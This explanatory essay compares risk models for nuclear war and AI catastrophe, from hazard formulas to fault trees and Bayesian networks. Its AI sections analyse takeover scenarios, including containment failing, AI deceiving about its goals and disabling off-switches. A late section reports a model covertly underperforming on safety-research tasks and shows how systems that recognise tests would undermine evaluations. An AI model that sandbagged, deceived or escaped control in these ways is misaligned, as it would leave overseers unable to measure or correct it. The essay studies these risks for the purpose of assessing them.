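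Modellers can also report only a lower bound, without estimating the missing part. As Baum and colleagues describe it, Hellman's 2008 model covers a single pathway, in which a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis leads to full-scale nuclear war. He used 0.06 initiating events a year, a one-third chance that each becomes a crisis, a 10 to 50 percent chance that a crisis leads to the first use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50 percent chance that this use escalates to full-scale war. Together these give a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. If his rough figure of 1 percent a year for all causes is right, pathways outside the model account for 50 to 98 percent of the risk.

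Such a figure is a lower bound only if the probabilities on the listed pathways are not too high. Hellman had no record from which to estimate the probabilities of his last two steps, and the Browns Ferry operators showed that a model can also overlook ways people prevent disaster. The description "at least 0.02 percent" would be fairer with "if these assumptions hold" added.

A lower bound on the risk of AI catastrophe can be enough to justify a precaution. If the known routes to catastrophe already carry a 1 percent risk, a cheap safeguard against them may be worth having whatever the unknown routes add. But showing that a system is safe to release requires an upper bound, because the unknown routes could be much more dangerous than the known ones.

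Reactor engineers get an upper limit on risk by assuming the worst, for example that a fire destroys everything in a room. The worst outcome of an unknown AI failure is the catastrophe itself, so this assumption alone cannot be used to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Developers could instead look for a step that every route must include, just as an animal virus must pass every barrier before it infects a person. If a system could not cause a catastrophe without internet access, cutting off that access would block both listed and unlisted routes. But showing that no route avoids the step again requires a complete list. A system without internet access might, for example, persuade a user to act for it.

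## Can a yearly rate describe a danger that comes only once?

Even with a complete list of pathways, modellers would have to decide how the risk is spread over time. Most estimates of nuclear war risk are yearly rates, which suit a stationary hazard, one whose probability per year stays roughly constant. But many people expect an AI catastrophe, if it comes, to follow a one-time transition, such as the arrival of AI systems that outperform human experts.

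The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*, between state risks and step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent in it. If nobody deflects asteroids, for example, one is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The article calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

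State risks and step risks have different implications for how fast technology should advance. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes step risks as a series of experiments, each with some chance of destroying civilisation. If that chance is the same whenever the experiment is run, the timing doesn't affect the total risk. With a state risk, getting through the dangerous period faster reduces the total. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a major reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

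### Adding up the hazard

A more general version of the constant-rate formula covers both kinds of risk. The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per year at a given moment, provided that none has happened yet. If H is the sum of the hazard over a period, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A constant hazard of 1 percent a year for 85 years gives an H of 0.85 and a P of 57 percent. So does a hazard of zero for 84 years followed by one year with a hazard of 0.85. The average hazard is 1 percent a year in both cases, but in the second case no single year has a hazard near 1 percent.

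Under the formula, any constant hazard also makes a catastrophe certain eventually, because H keeps growing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that long-term survival is possible only if H stays finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer. If the hazard started at 1 percent a year and fell by 2 percent of its value each year, H would never exceed 0.5, and the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be 39 percent. A single transition also adds only a finite amount to H. One with a 10 percent risk adds 0.105, and nothing more once it has passed safely.

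### What quiet years teach

Suppose an analyst believes that nuclear war has a constant yearly rate but doesn't know what it is. Statisticians often describe such uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a length of time b. Its mean is a/b, and after w wars in T years the mean becomes

(a + w) / (b + T)

With a shape of 1 and a length of 50 years, the analyst starts with an estimate of 2 percent a year. After 50 years without the event, the estimate falls to 1 percent. A more confident analyst might start with a shape of 10 and a length of 500 years, which also gives 2 percent, but the same 50 years would lower that estimate only to 1.8 percent.

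Quiet years have a different effect when the danger comes from a transition that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the transition will come in one of the next fifty years, each equally likely, and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The table compares this case with the first analyst's constant rate.

| Quiet years so far | Estimate of the constant yearly rate | Risk from the transition in the coming year | Risk when the transition comes |
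|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 40 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 49 | 1.0% | 10% | 10% |

As years pass without a catastrophe, the estimate of the constant rate falls. The yearly risk from the transition rises, because fewer years remain in which the transition could happen. The 10 percent chance that the transition proves disastrous doesn't change, because the years before it would be free of catastrophe either way.

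If the analyst were unsure whether the transition would ever come, quiet years could lower their estimate of the chance that it will. People could also use the time to make the transition safer, which would reduce the 10 percent, but the quiet years would not be evidence that they had succeeded. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related distinction, in reviewing how existential risks have changed since he wrote *The Precipice*, between lowering a risk and discovering that it was lower all along. Fifty years without nuclear war can lower an estimate in the second way even if the danger has stayed the same.

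### Nuclear risk is not constant

The first analyst's calculation assumes a constant rate, but nuclear risk has varied enormously. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably contained more than 10 percent of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. If so, that month was at least 88 times as dangerous as the average other month. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

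This is a good defence if crises arrive at random. Suppose one comes every fifty years on average and one in ten leads to war. Someone who can't predict their timing then faces a steady risk of 0.2 percent a year, although nearly all the danger falls within the few weeks of a crisis. Once a crisis has begun, the relevant figure is the 10 percent chance of war, not the yearly average.

Hellman's defence doesn't cover a lasting change in the rate. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, notes that the number of nuclear-armed states rose from five in 1970 to nine by 2006, and concludes that any model with a constant or declining risk is probably wrong. He still uses a constant rate as a first approximation, and counts one major crisis in the 57 years after the Cuban crisis, the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Ord thinks the chance of a nuclear war starting has risen since he wrote *The Precipice*.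 If the danger has grown, quiet years in the 1970s are weaker evidence about the 2020s.

Counting crises instead of years avoids some of this problem but leaves very little data. Steward, in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, identifies three crises in which nuclear war was a credible threat: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. If each had a 10 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all three would still have been 73 percent. Steward concludes that the evidence can't distinguish a nuclear war every 100 years from one every 10,000 years.

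### The record that survivors see

The record for natural dangers is far longer. Ord argues in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that natural disasters can't carry a 1 percent risk of human extinction per century, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries. If the risk were that high, the chance of surviving so long would be about two in a billion.

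One objection is that people who look back will always find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, because no one would be left to look if it had died out. The record of survival may therefore understate the danger, an effect that some philosophers call an anthropic shadow.

Others reply that survival is still evidence of safety. If 1,000 planets each face a 1 percent risk of extinction and another 1,000 each face a 50 percent risk, about 990 of the first group and 500 of the second will still have inhabitants afterwards. Someone who knows only that their own planet survived should think it about twice as likely to belong to the safer group as to the riskier one. The objectors answer that observers should take their own existence as given, and that observers on either kind of planet will see a record of survival. More data can't settle this, because the two sides disagree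 about whether a person's existence counts as evidence.

Evidence from other species partly avoids the dispute, since people could still have been here if other mammals had died out much faster than they did. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based partly on how long mammal species typically last, that puts the risk of human extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 per century. This is close to Ord's figure of one in 10,000 per century.

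The objection matters less for nuclear war, because many people might survive one and record it. The record is seriously misleading only if such wars kill nearly everyone. Suppose half of all possible histories since 1955 contained a nuclear war. If each war left nine tenths of humanity alive, 53 percent of the people alive today, counted across all those histories, would have no nuclear war in their past. If each war left only a tenth alive, 91 percent would have none.

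This distortion also has a fairly small effect on counts of near misses. Suppose that one crisis in ten wiped out humanity. Survivors' histories would contain only the other nine tenths, so an estimate of how often crises occur based on those histories would be 10 percent too low. The histories would be far more misleading about how crises end, since humanity would have survived every crisis in them.

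### Dangers that come in stages

AI companies release new systems several times a year, and any of them might fail dangerously. If every release carried the same unknown risk, we could learn as much about it from safe releases as we can about a constant yearly rate from quiet years, and near misses would add more evidence. But new systems are usually more capable than old ones. If the danger tripled with each release, the last in a long series would carry about two thirds of the total hazard, so a perfect record before it would leave most of the danger still to come.

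It may also be a mistake to tie the danger to releases. Misalignment means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. To assess this risk, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, considers periodic risk assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at release (*June 2026 Progress Report*, 2026). A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an assessment at release comes too late to cover that period. Periodic assessments treat the danger as a state risk, which lasts as long as the company is running such models.

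In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, "decisive" AI catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as misinformation and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same distinction for risks to society as a whole. Its accumulative risks include concentration of power and "enfeeblement".

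A gradual path to collapse gives people more chances to learn, but only if they measure how well society recovers from each shock. Suppose a major shock arrives once every ten years on average, and the chance that a shock causes a collapse rises steadily from zero to 20 percent over fifty years. The chance of a collapse is 12 percent in the first 25 years and, if society survives them, 31 percent in the next 25. An analyst who counted only collapses would probably see none in the first 25 years and might conclude that society was safe, while one who measured recovery could see the danger growing. Kasirzadeh leaves open how much damage society could take before such a collapse becomes possible, so her account doesn't yet provide a probability.

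Some gradual paths to catastrophe may have no sudden final event. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a sequence in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, lose meaningful influence and eventually lose any realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegation alone isn't a catastrophe, because people may keep the power to replace the systems. The hazard formula is hard to apply to such a sequence because it needs a date for the catastrophe. A modeller would have to choose an observable date, such as the year in which a government could no longer run its essential services without AI.

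### Letting the hazard change

The simplest alternative to a yearly rate is to estimate the timing of a transition separately from its danger:

P = Σ (chance that the transition comes in year t) × (chance of catastrophe if it comes in year t)

If AI then advances faster than expected, the modeller can move the transition to an earlier date without assuming that it has become more dangerous, and can consider separately whether an earlier transition is riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model of competition between companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a reason to think it could be. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

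A modeller can also tie the risk to what AI can do instead of to a period of time. For example, in 2025 Murray and colleagues asked how much an attacker would gain from an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. Their estimates don't depend on when such a system arrives.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lets the hazard change continuously. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At each moment,

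hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

The state hazard is the danger of operating the current model. The step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast capability is growing. S measures how much safety researchers have learned so far, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the total hazard.

Gan takes two main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of humanity irreversibly losing control of AI. That chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. In Gan's model, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and three quarters of H comes from the last three months.

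Because of this steep rise, a good early record is almost no evidence of safety. After 15 months without a catastrophe, the chance that one is still to come would be about 65 percent, only slightly below the original 75 percent. An analyst who spread the same H evenly over the 18 months would estimate that chance at about 20 percent.

Gan also uses the model to test a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap each company's monthly risk, for example at 1 percent. In Gan's version, the cap is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and development may take up to 30 months. If all three companies stayed at the cap for the full 30 months, the total risk would reach 77 percent. The cap alone therefore guarantees little, although the simulated policies that comply with it carry much less risk because the hazard is below the cap most of the time. Gan suggests that regulators could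 limit H directly.

The model includes both of Bostrom's categories, state risk and step risk. Slower development leaves the total step risk unchanged but adds months of state risk. If safety research achieved nothing, one of the rules that slow development would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If the research works at the rate Gan assumes, the extra time can lower the risk substantially. In the model, half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard, but this share is an assumption, and no data yet show what it should be.

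Gan presents the numbers as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates. Other forecasts that Gan mentions are much lower. One group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. In the model, the danger ends when the 18 months do. If it continued afterwards, a state risk would remain, which a yearly rate might describe well.

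A dynamic Bayesian network has a separate copy of its variables for each period, so it can include evidence as it arrives. In an invented example, an AI company's safeguards have a 20 percent chance of being weak. With weak safeguards, a release has a 50 percent chance of a near miss and a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe. With strong safeguards, the chances are 5 percent and 0.1 percent. The first release therefore has about a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The company keeps the same safeguards for its next system, which is three times as dangerous.

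| What happened at the first release | Chance that the safeguards are weak | Risk of catastrophe at the second release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 0.9% |
| A near miss | 71% | 4.4% |

An uneventful first release is evidence that the safeguards work, but the second release is still almost twice as risky as the first was. An estimate that assumed a constant rate would have fallen after the first release. The network can represent what the analyst has learned about the safeguards separately from the growing danger of the systems, but modellers would need a new set of probabilities whenever the relationships between its variables changed.

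### Comparing AI with nuclear war

The same total risk from a transition gives different yearly figures depending on how many years it is spread over. A 10 percent risk spread over the next fifty years is about 0.2 percent a year, a fifth of Hellman's 1 percent for nuclear war. If the transition is due within two years, the same 10 percent is about 5 percent a year, five times Hellman's figure.

A fairer comparison uses the total probability of the same outcome over the same period. Specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI a 12 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and nuclear weapons 8 percent. Those two numbers can be compared directly, but extending them beyond 2100 requires an assumption about each danger. At a constant rate, nuclear weapons would add roughly another 8 percent risk over the following 78 years. AI might add almost no risk if the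 transition had already gone well, but nearly all of its risk might remain if it had not yet happened.

The difference also affects when precautions have to be ready. If a government is ten years late in finishing a measure to prevent mistaken nuclear launches, it has run an avoidable risk in the meantime, but the measure still protects people from then on. A safeguard for a one-time transition is useless if it is finished after the transition.

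## What have models of AI catastrophe borrowed from these models?

A fault tree does not need a yearly rate, so it can describe a transition that happens only once. Barrett and Baum, who built the 2013 model of mistaken nuclear launches with one co-author, later drew a fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017). They cited their nuclear tree as a precedent and argued that an AI catastrophe, though new in some ways, would still result from a series of events involving people and the technology they build.

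### A fault tree of superintelligence

The tree covers one scenario in detail. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces a more capable AI, which does the same, and this "takeoff" ends in a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. This catastrophe is the tree's top event, and it occurs only if six conditions all hold.

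| Condition | What the tree shows beneath it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | No further detail |
| Someone builds a seed AI | A new design, a simulated human brain, or another kind |
| Containment fails | Limits on the takeoff fail, and the superintelligence is unconfined or escapes |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Thirty ways of failing |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | No further detail |
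| Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | No further detail |

The thirty failures combine three approaches to safety (a mathematical proof before launch, training during the takeoff, and anything else) with five ways each can fail, such as a coding error or a flawed theory, and two periods, before and during the takeoff. Barrett and Baum also added decisions, which turn parts of the tree into an influence diagram. For example, a review board might stop a large project to build a partly brain-like AI but have little effect on an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. The diagram therefore has a separate arrow from the board to each kind of project.

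Barrett and Baum treated each event as either happening or not, and gave none a probability because they thought that rigorous estimates would take much more research. But the choice of gates alone can make the risk large or small, and they labelled two of the gates "AND/OR?". One of these joins four measures that developers could build in before launch, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI improves. The gate should be AND if any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, since all four would have to fail, and OR if safety requires all four, since a single failure would make the AI unsafe. If each measure fails half the time, independently of the others, the chance of overall failure is about 6 percent with an AND gate and 94 percent with an OR gate. The nuclear modellers could base their gates on NORAD's procedures, but nobody has such rules for a superintelligence.

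Another of Barrett and Baum's gates seems to contain a slip. They write that containment fails if the limits on the takeoff fail "or" if containment of the superintelligence fails, but then explain that both have to fail. Only the explanation fits their definition, because an AI that becomes superintelligent but stays confined has not gained power over the world. If each safeguard independently fails half the time, an "or" gate gives a 75 percent chance of failure, while an "and" gate gives 25 percent.

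Parts of the tree are out of date. It has a branch for scanning and simulating a human brain, but none specifically for language models, which are the subject of the newest risk models. Language models would fall under its branches for general intelligence or "other" designs, so these catch-all branches have proved useful. The tree also leaves out misuse by people whose AI does what they ask. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. An AI agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group, without any takeoff or superintelligence.

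Some later work has also mapped pathways without quantifying them. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), Chin classifies risks along seven dimensions, such as intent and reach, and traces the steps from a hazard to the harm it causes.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step in a six-step chain: (1) by 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and understand their situation well enough to gain power; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially useful ones that do; (4) some of the dangerous systems cause great harm; (5) they take over completely; and (6) the takeover destroys humanity's potential. Each probability assumes that the earlier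 steps have happened, and multiplying them gives about 5 percent.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, led by David Manheim, built this argument into a software model, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version made with Analytica, Lumina's program for drawing influence diagrams. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was 9.15 percent. A curve fitted to the spread of their estimates implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent.

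The developers hoped that a shared model would help people who disagree about AI. Their precedent was a model that helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan in a dispute over old oil platforms off California. But those organisations were deciding what to do with platforms that already existed. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept his six steps at all, so the software shows no result for them.

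When the software replaces each of Carlsmith's estimates with a wide range and multiplies them, the median risk falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent. An earlier essay, *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, found the same kind of fall. Someone could easily misread these results as showing that greater uncertainty makes catastrophe less likely.

A two-step chain shows why this is wrong. If we put each step at 50 percent, the probability of both is 25 percent. Now suppose each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The product is then 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent, each equally likely. The median falls to 9 percent, but the mean is still 25 percent, and the mean is the number to use in a decision. If the chain instead listed two problems that people must solve to survive, the same uncertainty would raise the median risk from 75 to 91 percent and leave the mean at 75.

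The mean stays the same only if the two uncertainties are independent. If both steps have a probability of 10 percent or both have 90 percent, the mean rises to 41 percent. The developers accept that their inputs are probably linked, but the software treats them as independent.

The developers also discuss whether catastrophe or survival should be the outcome that needs many conditions. Carlsmith's chain underestimates the risk because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe, while a chain of conditions for survival overestimates it by leaving out ways people might survive without meeting those conditions. The developers would like to compare a model of each kind, but they built only the kind in which catastrophe needs many conditions.

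Users can allow for flaws in Carlsmith's argument by averaging its result with an estimate based on broader considerations, such as how reliable long-range forecasts are. For example, if the six steps give 9 percent and the broader considerations give 1 percent, weighting the steps three times as heavily gives an average of 7 percent. This resembles Ord and colleagues' correction for arguments that may be wrong, and the weights are just as hard to justify. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that people who discussed the model wanted more weight on the broader considerations than the default setting gave them, partly because financial markets had not reacted as if transformative AI were near.

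*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (TD_Pilditch, 2022) applies a Bayesian network and simulations to a similar problem. The original was a prize competition entry posted in November 2022. The amended version focuses on the chance of a catastrophic loss of control if people have built artificial general intelligence by 2070. TD_Pilditch added that the rapid development of GPT models had probably raised several of the inputs, especially those for how soon people could build such a system.

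### A bow-tie model of losing control

A bow-tie model from June 2026 estimates the total probability of its top event, humanity losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The diagram shows six threats that lead to this event and two or three barriers that might stop each threat. The modellers took a starting probability for each threat and a failure rate for each barrier from published work, or inferred them where they found no direct figure.

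| Threat | Starting probability | Failure rates of the barriers | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| Deception about its goals | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| Permanently fixed bad values | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| Disabled off-switches | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

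The contributions add up to about 12 percent. A Monte Carlo simulation with a range around each input gave a median of 12.8 percent and a 90 percent range of 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

That range is far too narrow. The simulation drew every input independently, so high draws for some inputs mostly cancelled out low draws for others. But someone who is too hopeful about one barrier is probably too hopeful about the others. Setting every input to the optimistic end of the modellers' own ranges gives 4 percent, and the pessimistic end gives 30 percent.

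The central estimate has a similar problem, because the model multiplies the barriers' failure rates as if the barriers failed independently. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the threats' contributions would add up to 38 percent.

The modellers point out that their result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak support because they took many of their inputs from the same literature. They also inferred the starting probability of power-seeking partly from a survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent. The respondents had presumably already allowed for safeguards, and the model then applies its own barriers on top.

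The modellers make a more serious error when they conclude, from an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale that goes up to 10, that safeguards would limit the harm in most cases after people lose control. Their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that factor the figure is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six different consequences. The 1.85 therefore gives no reason to expect a mild outcome if control is lost.

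### Scenarios and thresholds

The two leading proposals today are narrower and have been developed mainly for cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, compares them and draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Both proposals' lead authors helped write the paper, so it isn't an outside review.

Murray and colleagues propose estimating the damage from specific scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small company, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, so they model a small selection. They admit that this selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, but think new kinds will be a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

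A small fault tree inside a Bayesian network gives the chance of success. Besides AND and OR gates, the tree has a CHOICE gate for attackers who must commit to one route. For example, a thief might smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure. If each route works 30 percent of the time, an OR gate gives a 51 percent chance and a CHOICE gate gives 30 percent.

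Networks of this kind usually include a "leak", a catch-all pathway that Murray and colleagues set to zero for simplicity. Adding a 1 percent leak to the two 30 percent routes hardly changes the chance of success. If each listed route worked only one time in a thousand, the same leak would make success six times as likely. Leaving out the leak is therefore more reasonable for common cybercrime than for rare catastrophes.

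Jackson and colleagues want to know when the risk from AI becomes intolerable. Most companies' safety thresholds describe what a system can do. The AI company Magic, for instance, uses a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Such a threshold does not show how much harm would follow. Their proposed Bayesian network would connect a system's abilities to the behaviour of attackers and defenders, and give the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. For phishing, the use of fake messages to steal information, the growth in attacks could depend on which AI tools are available and how well existing filters work.

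| | Scenarios (Murray and colleagues) | Thresholds (Jackson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Expected damage per year | Probability that the risk is intolerable |
| Dependence | Each step assumes that earlier steps succeeded, and steps can share a cause | Arrows and probability tables connect the variables |
| Defences | Mostly part of the estimated success rate of each step | Separate variables |
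| Feedback | A snapshot of one year | No loops, but regular updates |

Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulations, which they say typically need historical data. They exaggerate the contrast, since Murray and colleagues put fault trees inside a Bayesian network and run Monte Carlo simulations on expert estimates. The more important difference between the proposals is how they treat defences. If a better phishing filter has its own variable, an analyst can change that variable and see how the risk changes. If experts have already included the filter in their estimate of a success rate, they may have to estimate that rate again, which was one of the difficulties with the bioterrorism assessment.

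Neither proposal handles feedback well. During an attack that lasts for days, defenders respond and attackers change tactics, and both sides' methods also change from month to month. Workshop participants discussed using a separate copy of each variable for every period, or simulating attackers and defenders as separate agents, but these approaches need many more inputs. Feedback is central to Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which failures spread between weakened institutions and worsen one another. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for such diffuse harms.

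### What the workshop left open

The participants did not agree on which diagram suits which AI risk. If two groups model the same attack with different diagrams, it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the evidence or the structure. Most participants expected the field to need several models, which analysts could average as weather forecasters do. Two models might disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard would prevent the most, which may be enough for a decision. Such agreement means less if the models share an assumption, such as independence.

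Modelling dependence between inputs can require many more estimates. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs form forty-five. Experts would have to estimate the strength of each link with little evidence, so a more realistic model could produce more uncertain results. A simpler model might be more useful if its inputs include the few shared causes that matter most.

Validation is harder still because no AI catastrophe has occurred, so researchers cannot check a model against past events as an insurer can with floods. Participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. In a randomised trial, for example, novice hackers could attempt one step of an attack with or without an AI system, and researchers could compare the results with the model's estimate.

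Murray and colleagues tried a simpler test on one of their expert reviewers. They secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention and could recognise wrong numbers. It is weaker evidence that the other nine were right, because the false values may have been easier to spot than unintentional errors.

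Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether a network would have predicted real attacks from earlier data. Two candidates are the 2025 spying campaign and a case from earlier that year, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. This test would be useful if the modellers fixed the network beforehand and also counted the attacks it predicted that never happened. Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing the network's results with red-team exercises, in which experts look for ways to misuse a system. But such exercises are also among the network's proposed inputs, and using the same ones for both purposes would repeat the circular validation of SpillOver, the tool for ranking animal viruses.

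### One ability that helps at every step

Safeguards that shared a cause of failure were a problem for the nuclear and laboratory models. In AI models, an attacker's successes can also share a cause. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. All five succeed about 3 percent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 percent of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

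AI pushes the answer towards the higher figure because one system can help with every step. In the workshop's example, a system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose the attackers have a 50 percent chance of having a good enough AI system. Each step succeeds 90 percent of the time with the system and 10 percent of the time without it. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but all five succeed 30 percent of the time, almost ten times as often as they would if the steps were independent.

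Multiplying the steps gives the correct result, however closely they are linked, if experts estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. In this example the correct estimates are 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 percent, because each success makes it more likely that the attackers have the good system. Carlsmith uses conditional estimates of this kind, as do Murray and colleagues. These estimates avoid the error only if people adjust their answers enough. An expert who kept answering 50 percent would still get a product of 3 percent.

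Dependence between inputs outside the chain also affects the estimate. Murray and colleagues do not model the connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks probably attract more people. Suppose there could be either 100 attackers with a 10 percent chance of success each or 300 with a 30 percent chance each, and both cases are equally likely. Averaging the two inputs separately gives 200 attackers and a 20 percent chance, or 40 expected successes. The correct average is 50, because the two cases produce 10 and 90 expected successes.

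### Systems that react to tests

Modellers also rely on tests to find out what an AI system can do, but an AI system, unlike a reactor pump, might behave differently because it is being tested. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 percent on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

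Murray and colleagues assume that tests measure a system's abilities accurately. They recognise that a system might underperform on the tests, deliberately or because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out its abilities. Every risk model that used those test results would then underestimate the risk. They expect that if modellers included the probability of this happening, it would matter more than any other input.

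An invented example shows how much difference it could make. Suppose a new system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Each test detects 90 percent of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. In the last column, half of all dangerous systems recognise every test and always pass.

| Tests passed | Chance that the system is dangerous if none can hide it | Chance if half of dangerous systems can |
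|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 | About one in a million | 5.3% |

Five independent tests are almost conclusive if no system can hide its abilities, but if half of the dangerous ones can, the first test removes most of the risk that testing can remove, and repeating it hardly helps. The bioterrorism assessment also had to deal with adversaries who adapt, but its main evidence about their abilities did not come from the adversaries themselves. A modeller can add a variable for whether the system recognises tests, and give more weight to evidence that does not depend on whether it does, such as records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

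## Have governments used these models to make decisions?

Governments do not appear to have based any major decision about nuclear weapons on a model like the 2013 fault tree. American officials assess nuclear risk mostly by reading intelligence reports and using their own judgement. By contrast, European and Californian rules already call for AI risk assessments, although researchers have not agreed on how to do them.

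### From a petition to an act of Congress

In 2008, Hellman published a risk estimate of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year and asked for official studies to check it. He told readers that nuclear deterrence put them at as much risk as having at least 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants around their homes. Those numbers match his estimate if each plant carries a one-in-a-million risk per year.

Seven people endorsed a statement urging scientists to carry out "in-depth risk analyses of nuclear deterrence" and to raise an alarm if the results justified it. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the seven included two Nobel laureates and a former director of the National Security Agency. The analyses would not change the country's military posture, so nobody could call the proposal too dangerous. In *How risky is nuclear optimism?*, Hellman (2011) suggested that Congress request the analysis and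 that the National Academies perform it, as they were then doing for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Congress ordered a study from the National Academies in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the Department of Defense paid for it. The study closely resembles Hellman's proposal, but that doesn't show that his campaign caused it. Congress also asked for less than he wanted. The National Academies reviewed methods of analysing nuclear risk and how the government used them, but did not estimate the risk.

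### What an overall figure is worth

In their first report (2023), the National Academies concluded that there is little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war and that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on. They called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear" because the uncertainties are large and decision makers differ in how much risk they will accept.

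The National Academies saw more value in narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to notice a given level of radiation, or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit and how often. Engineers can test a detector repeatedly, which nobody can do with a nuclear crisis. The National Academies also thought that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones, and easier to explain.

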